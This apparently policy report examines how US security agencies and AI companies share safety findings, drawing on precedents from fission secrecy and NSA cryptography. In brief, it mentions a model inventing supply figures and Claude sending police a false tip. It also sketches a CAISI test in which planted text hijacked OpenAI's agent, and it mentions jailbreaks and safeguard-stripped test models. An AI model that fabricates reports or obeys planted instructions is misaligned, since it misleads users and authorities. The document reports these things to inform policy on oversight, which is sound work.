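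Competition law mainly affects sharing between companies. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compared test results and then all delayed their new models, a court might treat the delay as either a safety measure or a cartel. The Forum had to design its exchange to comply with antitrust law. A company that reports privately to the Pentagon faces less antitrust risk, but the Pentagon would need legal advice before it brought its eight suppliers together to compare failures.

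Reports to the government can also become public. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, and The Intercept used it to get the AI contracts. Agencies may withhold classified material and confidential business information, but the agency, not the company, decides what to black out. If OpenAI is right about the "minimal refusal rates" document, the government released a rejected draft by mistake. A company's lawyers could reasonably worry that a report on a serious flaw would get out the same way. But the public learned about the contracts through this act, and exempting more records from it would limit what the public can find out.

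### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress has already dealt with several of these worries for information about cyberattacks. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies share signs of an attack, and ways of defending against it, with the government or each other. Sharing is voluntary, and companies must remove personal information first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) says the act protects companies from liability and antitrust claims over this sharing, and exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure requirements. Inside Privacy notes that the act also limits the risk that a company gives up its legal privilege by sharing. Legal privilege is the right to keep communications with its lawyers confidential.

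The act covers cyber threats and does not specifically mention AI. The government's programme under the act shares "indicators", which are technical signs that an attack is imminent or under way, or may already have succeeded. A jailbreak that hackers are using to steal data probably qualifies, but a model's invented supply figures and Claude's false tip to the police do not, because nobody was attacking anything. It is less clear whether distillation attacks qualify. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports the view of Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He thought the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but wanted Congress to add distillation.

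As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not renewed the act past December 11. The original ten-year term ended in September 2025. The act has since lapsed twice, for six weeks in late 2025 and for three days in early 2026, and each lapse was followed by a short extension, according to Bureaucracy Times. MeriTalk reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal unless it also stops federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

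On December 3 the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, started the process for a vote on a bill that would fund the government temporarily and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that he had not yet released the text. The White House budget office is preparing for temporary funding until March 31, according to *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026). Earlier funding bills extended the act, so another short extension seems most likely.

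The lapses are a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is only weak evidence that companies would keep sharing without protection, because they could expect Congress to restore it. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reported that the February 2026 renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date. The members of Daniel's group had also joined it to share, so they would probably be among the last to stop. If the law matters more to newcomers, as he suggests, it could matter a good deal for AI, because most reporting of AI failures between companies and the military would be new.

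### Who pays for disclosure, and what a law could change

Reporting bad news usually hurts the sender and helps others. If Google told the Pentagon that Gemini miscounts supplies, it might lose orders to OpenAI. Army units and hospitals would benefit, and so might OpenAI if its model had the same fault. An officer who reports that an agent failed has to explain why the unit relied on it, and may have changed jobs before a better version arrives. Threat reports are easier to send because the sender is usually a victim. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign also showed that its monitoring worked. GAO could publish bad news about four models because it doesn't sell any.

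Congress could remove much of the legal risk by extending the 2015 act's protections to AI failures. The House's defence bill would not go that far, since its AI provisions concern cybersecurity. In November Representative Morgan Luttrell introduced a bill to create a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. Nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Such protection needs limits, or a company could report a flaw mainly to keep the evidence from people it had harmed.

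Congress could also require military AI contracts to give cleared company staff access to logs, and require the Pentagon to tell suppliers about failures and write an unclassified version of each report. But that version may be useless if the secret detail caused the failure, and no law can remove secrets from a model's weights. A reporting duty would also be hard to enforce on a classified network, because the people able to notice that a unit had not reported a failure would mostly be its own superiors.

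## How have informal arrangements between soldiers and scientists worked before?

If nobody can enforce a reporting duty on a classified network, coordination depends heavily on people sharing information, or keeping quiet about it, because someone they trust has asked them to. Physicists working on uranium relied on this kind of trust from 1939, and academic cryptographers reached a similar understanding with the NSA around 1980. Both groups were mostly trying to keep information out of print while passing it to a smaller circle. An AI company has to do the same with a jailbreak it hasn't yet fixed.

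### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York to escape the coming war, learned in January 1939 that uranium nuclei could split. He saw that if each fission released more than one neutron on average, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976).

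On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work on fission. He said physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his uranium research and didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

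No one had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would help show whether a chain reaction was possible, so Szilard and his friends drew up a more careful plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the plan but agreed to go along with the majority. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Szilard's group also brought in the editor of the Physical Review, who handled nearly all the important American work.

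Joliot-Curie refused. He cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported on neutrons from the Washington laboratory. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a harmless by-product, but Joliot-Curie still wanted to publish. His colleagues later recalled that they had thought a bomb was many years away and had feared losing money for nuclear power research if someone else published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, especially since, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind it. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or another leading physicist had written to them.

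In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the Columbia group then published too. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and in Germany three physicists wrote to the authorities about uranium. A single refusal had ended the plan, although almost everyone else had accepted it.

### Breit's committee

Szilard kept trying in early 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, then asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. The result meant that a reactor could slow its neutrons with graphite, which is cheap and plentiful. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side and Fermi kept the number secret. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they never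 had enough of.

The secrecy also seems to have misled America's allies. French physicists who escaped to Britain had already settled on heavy water, and the British followed their lead. If the Americans had sent manuscripts to allied laboratories, as Szilard proposed in 1939, the British might have taken graphite more seriously.

On June 15, 1940, the Physical Review printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, later called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. A few weeks earlier, Louis Turner at Princeton had written a paper predicting that this process would lead to another new element, later called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard had persuaded Turner to hold the paper back. McMillan and Abelson hadn't connected their work with fission, so they had no reason to keep it quiet. Similarly, the staff at Oak Ridge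 a few years later couldn't guard against a danger that nobody had explained to them.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on publications, and he chaired its group on uranium. Weart dates Breit's proposal to about the start of June, while Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, puts it in April. Breit wrote to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones, and showed the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date.

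Within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission. The government took no part, and the only help Szilard had received from it was an admiral's suggestion, at a meeting in April, that the physicists might censor themselves.

Breit's plan was close to Szilard's, but Breit had advantages Szilard lacked. He held a position at the National Academy, so editors weren't dealing with a private individual. He also needed only American cooperation, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when the war began. Most importantly, he proposed his plan while the German army was overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier.

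A halt in publication can itself reveal secret work. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through American journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make about uranium. He found none, and he noticed that the best-known fission researchers had stopped publishing altogether. He inferred that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April to say so. Soviet spies had already reported on the British bomb project, so Flerov's letter may not have changed much. But an AI company that abruptly stopped publishing on one capability could give a rival a similar hint.

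### Secret discoveries in cryptography

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, realised that the recipient could instead give everyone a key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974, but GCHQ kept all of this work secret.

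Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the same idea, now called public-key encryption, in 1976. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its own work until 1997. The secrecy probably did civilians little harm, since they had to wait only a few years and few of them had computers to connect, but it didn't gain GCHQ much either.

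With the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an intelligence agency helped civilians without telling them how. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM submitted one and the NSA evaluated it. Outsiders were suspicious of the final design for two reasons. IBM had shortened the key from 64 bits to 56, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try. IBM also wouldn't explain all its criteria for the S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data. IBM said the NSA had found something sensitive in its tests and had asked the company to keep quiet.

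Some critics suspected that the NSA had built a trapdoor into the Data Encryption Standard, a hidden weakness that only the agency could use. *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), a staff report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes. The full study was classified and the public summary was only a few pages long, so critics had little they could check.

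Civilians learned the secret in 1990, when Eli Biham and Shamir published a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at the differences between the coded results. Differences that appear more often than chance would produce reveal parts of the key. DES resisted this attack unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, explained in 1994 that the company had known about the attack twenty years earlier and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. IBM had kept the method secret at the NSA's request because it would work against many other ciphers.

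The advice about the S-boxes was therefore good, but people had suspected the opposite for years. Designers of other ciphers also missed a warning they could have used. Biham and Shamir's method broke FEAL, which Japan's telephone company had introduced in the late 1980s. The NSA may still have been right to keep quiet, since publishing the attack would have helped foreign governments repair their ciphers. Intelligence agencies face the same choice when they find software flaws, and the US government now has a formal process for deciding which ones to disclose.

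The critics had a better case about the length of the key. In a 2014 review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten said he knew of no technical reason for the shorter key. NIST no longer had a written record of the decision. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist had argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key within a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. People who distrusted both features of DES were right about the key length, but in 1977 they had no good way to tell which of their suspicions was correct.

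### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at its next symposium on cryptography might break arms export law. Meyer worked for the NSA, but his letter gave only his home address. The institute held the symposium anyway, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal support. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

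Relations got worse the next year. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face up to two years in prison, then withdrew the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, complained in a speech that the government had too little control over civilian cryptography. By 1980, the Justice Department had concluded that applying export rules to publications was unconstitutional, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories. The NSA would therefore mostly have to rely on researchers' voluntary cooperation to see papers before publication.

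The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the group considered making authors submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA but decided against it. The members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily if they had a choice.

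The group recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each one promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still publish regardless of the panel's decision.

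Davida, the only member who dissented, opposed any restraint, partly because basic research is hard to separate from knowledge that applies directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to argue for controls.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers. It raised concerns about two and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. This is a good record, but the conditions were favorable. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. MIT already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA. The count also excludes papers by authors who chose not to take part. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip past it, particularly as more researchers entered the field.

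Wallerstein pointed out that few other sciences were as small as cryptography, or had a government agency that understood the work so well. AI research is a large field, but only a few companies build frontier models, and each releases a limited number a year. Voluntary review of new models under the June 2026 order is therefore closer to the cryptographers' situation than a review of AI papers would be.

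### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several ways to generate such numbers, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. The arrangement was officially a formal one, because the law required NIST to consult the NSA about standards, but in practice NIST relied a good deal on trust.

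The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step it has a secret number, s. It calculates sQ and publishes most of the result as its output. It also calculates sP, which gives the next secret number.

The NSA supplied both points, P and Q. Suppose that whoever chose them knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take the output, fill in the few missing bits by trial and error to recover sQ, and multiply it by d. Since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, the result gives the generator's next secret number, and from there every later output. Anyone else would have to work out d from P and Q, which is practically impossible.

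Researchers noticed the possible trapdoor in 2005, before NIST had published its standard. In 2006 others showed that the output wasn't quite random. NIST could have fixed this by discarding more bits, which would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that. NIST added a method for generating new points, but it recommended the original ones and required products to include them to pass its certification programme. The Pentagon was already using the generator as it stood, and NIST thought a trapdoor unlikely.

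In September 2013 the press reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. A few days later, NIST advised against using the generator. For the 2014 review, NIST's advisory committee assembled seven outside experts, including Felten and Rivest. Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and Rivest called it "almost certain", according to Reuters (2014). NIST staff told the panel that they had asked themselves whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to adopt an algorithm that could have one. By then, more than 50 certified products or components contained the generator.

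The committee said that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary, and should hire more technical staff. NIST agreed that it needed to strengthen its expertise. NIST had followed the consultation procedure in the law, but the procedure couldn't help much when the NSA had most of the knowledge.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

Doubts then spread to much more widely used work. In 2000 NIST had adopted a set of elliptic curves from the NSA for digital signatures, and these curves now protect a large share of internet connections. For each of the curves in question, the NSA supplied a number called a seed but never said where it came from. A hash function scrambles the seed, and the result fixes part of the curve's equation. Because nobody can run a hash backwards, the NSA couldn't have picked a weak curve and worked out which seed would produce it. But if it secretly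 knew how to break a small proportion of curves, it could have kept trying seeds until one produced such a curve.

In 2014 Rivest wrote that NIST's curves might be fine but that it seemed "prudent to assume the worst" and switch to others. Felten and others wanted NIST to choose new curves in public. The best account of the curves' seeds came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who remembered making them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He couldn't recall the exact words, and he died in 2023.

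He had apparently misremembered. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that an internal Claude model had found the answer. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reported that the model noticed that the top bits of certain blocks were always zero in several seeds, which is typical of a random-number generator common in the 1990s. The model then ran the generator backwards and found that each run had begun with a clock time from 1997 or 1998. The run that produced the most popular curve, P-256, started on August 16, 1997, and the NSA took the 1,842nd candidate.

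Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result and explained why it makes a backdoor much less plausible. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds after that second, it would have had only about a billion options. The most worrying method that critics had described needed about a thousand billion billion. Nobody has explained why the NSA passed over roughly half the usable seeds, but Valsorda's allowance of 16 is meant to cover that.

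Most specialists had trusted the curves all along, so it is easy to exaggerate the harm the silence did. Still, Valsorda thinks the speculation reduced confidence in sound systems, and two of the experts NIST had asked for advice wanted to replace curves that were probably fine. A note of the program and its starting times would have answered most of the doubts in 2000 and revealed almost nothing secret. By the time people asked, the NSA employee who was supposed to know could no longer remember reliably.

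### What restraint depended on

Breit's physicists and the NSA's reviewers both dealt with a small group of people who mostly knew each other. In 1940 the physicists also agreed on who the enemy was. The cryptographers and the NSA had no such agreement, because the NSA's work included breaking the kind of codes the cryptographers wanted to strengthen. AI companies and the Pentagon fall between these two cases, since both want to stop foreign hackers but can disagree about what the military may use a model for.

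The 1939 plan failed partly because its organisers had no standing in France. It also offered Joliot-Curie little protection if somebody else published anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's members have reduced that problem among themselves with a signed agreement, but a company outside the forum could still publish a jailbreak that the members were keeping secret. Even a loyal participant may publish something dangerous without realising that it is dangerous, as McMillan and Abelson did, so somebody has to explain at least roughly what is sensitive.

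After 2013 the NSA's good advice also became harder to use. Rivest suggested that if the agency wouldn't disclose its part in existing standards, people should treat any standard it had heavily influenced as tainted, unless outsiders had acceptable proof that it was secure. If the NSA asked an AI company to change a safeguard for a classified reason, the company would have the same trouble telling whether the change protected the public, as the S-boxes did, or mainly suited the agency.

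The NSA could often let others check its advice without publishing everything behind it. Felten said that NIST should at least have asked for evidence that the points in Dual_EC_DRBG were random, since the standard already required such evidence from anyone who generated their own points. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would be to let a few of the company's cleared engineers rerun the classified test and say whether the advice made sense.

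## How do American companies and security agencies share safety information now?

American companies and security agencies already do some joint testing. CAISI, the civilian testing body, receives new models from companies before their public release, and it can ask specialists from the Pentagon and other agencies to help examine them. Other channels deal with nuclear questions, jailbreaks, hacking ability and software flaws. All of them are voluntary. Much more is publicly known about what companies give the government than about what the government tells them in return.

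### CAISI's testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements let the institute examine each company's major new models before and after release. But they included no provision for making the results public and did not cover other frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

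By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a tester asks an ordinary model for help with a nerve agent, it will probably refuse, and the tester learns only that the refusal worked. A version that doesn't refuse shows what help the model can give, which is roughly what an attacker with a good jailbreak could get.

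CAISI doesn't employ experts on every kind of weapon, so it runs a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The institute set it up in November 2024 with members from the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health. CAISI deals with the company, and the other agencies lend people who can judge the model's answers. A computer scientist at CAISI might not know whether a model's advice on enriching uranium is correct, but somebody at an Energy Department laboratory would. Defence officials can also use the task force to learn about a model that the Pentagon hasn't bought. The May agreements allow testing in classified settings, so these specialists can use questions they couldn't send to a company's office.

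The best-known result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two ordinary security flaws in it and combined them with a hijacking attack, which uses planted text to give an agent new instructions. The combination worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day, according to accounts both organizations published that September.

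This is how sharing ought to work, but it was an easy case because OpenAI wanted to hear about the flaws, could fix them easily, and needed no secret information to understand them. The public doesn't know how many of the 40 evaluations found a serious problem, or whether any of them changed a company's plans.

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that at least one of the companies it tests finds the testing useful.

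Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could soften the findings to suit the industry. Others think the White House connection could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. The arrangement might also affect what companies are willing to share, since a firm may more readily trust a standards agency than the president's advisers with a model that lacks safeguards.

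### The nuclear filter

The most complete example of secret knowledge reaching a civilian product comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for America's nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to stop people from using Claude to help build a nuclear bomb, but its staff didn't know exactly which questions were dangerous, and a precise list of them would be partly a guide to designing a weapon. The NNSA had the knowledge, but it couldn't see users' conversations, and Anthropic didn't want to share them.

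NNSA specialists began testing Claude in a classified environment in April 2024. They used what they learned to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a student's question about how reactors work. The specialists kept the list general enough for Anthropic's engineers to use outside a secure room. The engineers then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones, and tested it on a few hundred invented conversations so that nobody had to share real ones.

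Anthropic announced the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous conversations, raised no false alarms, and was right about 96% of the time overall. Every error was a missed dangerous conversation, so roughly three-quarters of the test conversations must have been dangerous. In real use, almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics has an innocent reason, so the rate of false alarms matters much more than it did in the test. The test couldn't measure that rate well, because it had only about a hundred harmless examples, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

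Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on real conversations. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were testing harmful prompts and didn't know it was running.

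Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum so that they wouldn't each have to start from scratch with the NNSA. It is unclear how many have used it. A company that copied the classifier would need someone to keep it up to date, and only the NNSA can say whether its indicators still cover the right things.

The filter avoids part of the problem at Oak Ridge, where the colonel wanted to pass on safety rules without the physics. Anthropic can use the indicators without knowing all the reasons behind them, and it can count the filter's mistakes. But its staff may not recognise an approach to bomb design that isn't on the list. The method also suits nuclear weapons better than hacking. Few people have an ordinary reason to ask for the details of a warhead, but defenders and attackers can use exactly the same words to ask a model to find flaws in a program.

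### Sharing between companies

Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, a "flaw" might be a new jailbreak, and a "threat" might be a group trying to break into a model or manipulate it. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Military users can benefit indirectly. If Microsoft warned Google about a jailbreak that also works on Gemini, Google could protect the version on GenAI.mil. But SpaceX, whose Grok is on the same portal, isn't among the six companies that have taken part in the pilot. NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection haven't taken part either, so the pilot has included only half of the eight companies whose AI the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May.

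The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell what members send each other. Members may mostly report attacks and say less about failures of their own models. A published count of reports by type would help show whether this is so without revealing any particular flaw.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. When he cancelled an earlier signing, he said he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The cut in government access from 90 days to 30 was consistent with that concern.

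The order gave Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop the classified tests and design a voluntary framework for using them. If OpenAI is training a model that may be unusually good at hacking, it can ask the government whether the model meets the definition of a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon. NIST, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role in designing the process.

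If the model is covered, OpenAI may let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", which might be banks or power companies looking for security holes in their own software. If OpenAI planned to give the model to banks on October 1 and to the public in November, the government could have it from September 1. A company could also offer less time, such as three days. The government must meet conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, and guard against misuse by its own staff.

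OpenAI and the government can then choose the trusted partners together, but the order contains no selection criteria. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Mingyan Liu objects that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. A small hospital could need the help more than a large bank and not know how to ask for it.

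The clause against licensing also bars the government from using the order to require "preclearance", so OpenAI could publish the model regardless of what the NSA found. But later that month the government used one of its other powers to force Anthropic to take two models offline temporarily.

### What has happened to the testing framework

A White House official said that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration announced this on August 3 but didn't release the document, the measures it would use or a date when companies would start using it. A few days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*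 (Hess, 2026) had listed among the open questions how exactly the review would work and whether it would really be voluntary. The public couldn't answer either question because the framework was kept secret.

The framework was still secret in September, when CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

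OpenAI has said it took part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in early September that the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". He also mentioned working with the safety institutes in the United States and Britain, so CAISI may have done some of the testing. His comments show that a leading company was willing to submit an important model, but not whether the testers found anything, whether they told OpenAI enough to act on it, or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

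When the NSA reviewed cryptography papers around 1980, the public at least learned how many it had reviewed and how many it had concerns about. Similar figures for AI models would give people some idea of whether companies were using the framework and whether the government was finding problems.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

The administration launched Gold Eagle, the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, on July 14. The White House (2026) described it as a joint effort by Treasury, CISA, the Pentagon and private companies. Treasury houses it, partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws.

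Suppose a bank's AI model finds a security flaw in a free program that thousands of organisations use. The bank can report it through Gold Eagle, where software checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone else has already reported it. Reports that qualify go into VINCE, an existing system for coordinating repairs, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Specialists at Carnegie Mellon University can then work with the program's maintainers, and users get a warning when a repair is ready. The Pentagon would also benefit if the program runs on its networks.

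A senior official said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and checking reports of flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Its managers were still building a way to send details to those who needed them without leaks. In August, CISA announced the software for receiving reports. The agencies have apparently not published how many flaws they have handled, how many led to repairs, or how long repairs took.

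Specialists disagreed about how much the clearinghouse would add. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos, the security chief at the software company Corridor, said private companies were already doing the job well. He thought the government should rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships under Trump, instead of creating something new. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought that checking reports and removing duplicates could save overworked programmers a good deal of time. But she warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few paid analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service found that Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

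Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to whoever makes the software. He saw more value in a national body that warns people about serious flaws and tells them what to do. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are currently attacking, and could use that knowledge to prioritize repairs. This may be the most useful thing the security agencies could contribute, because a company often can't tell which of a hundred flaws a hostile government is most likely to use.

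Storing information about unrepaired flaws in one place also creates a target for hackers. In November hackers got into some of Treasury's financial crime systems, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. The breach didn't involve Gold Eagle, but it is unlikely to reassure a company deciding whether to send Treasury a list of its weaknesses.

Banks have another reason to hesitate. Treasury had promised to keep the results of their security scans private and away from regulators, but Gold Eagle exists to share findings across government. In American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub*, Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said the greatest danger was sharing serious flaws without knowing who would see them or how recipients could use them. Clear limits on who may use the information would help, as they do in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

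Gold Eagle also relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, which is due to expire on December 11. The senior official at the launch said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Software makers would still learn of flaws by other routes, but the companies' lawyers would have a new reason to advise against using Gold Eagle.

The order does not require the NSA to give the clearinghouse flaws it discovers itself. The agency may want to keep some for spying, and the government's separate process for deciding which flaws to disclose still applies. So Gold Eagle could tell the Pentagon about every flaw a bank finds without being able to warn the bank about one the NSA is using.

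Companies also share some threat information outside the order. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to join the clearinghouse and had promised to give federal officials early access to its threat intelligence.

### The security agencies' own obligations

Trump's memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, added to the security agencies' duties. Section 4(c) covers partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint research that the companies couldn't do alone. Section 4(f) covers exchanges of AI data and models between agencies, which must work across several "enclaves", networks that the agencies keep separate for security. An Army analyst might then use a model that an intelligence agency had adapted to read satellite images.

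Two other provisions deal more directly with safety. Section 5(e) calls for a joint strategy on managing AI risks, with basic security practices for every national security agency. Section 5(f) requires the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods for testing AI systems. If the Army and the CIA tested models the same way, each could make more use of the other's results. The standards could also help companies, but only if the agencies publish them or show them to company staff with security clearances.

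The 120-day deadline for all four provisions fell on October 3. It is uncertain whether the agencies met it. This is hard to tell from outside because White House officials review the strategy and the testing methods before publication, and the agencies may keep some of the methods classified.

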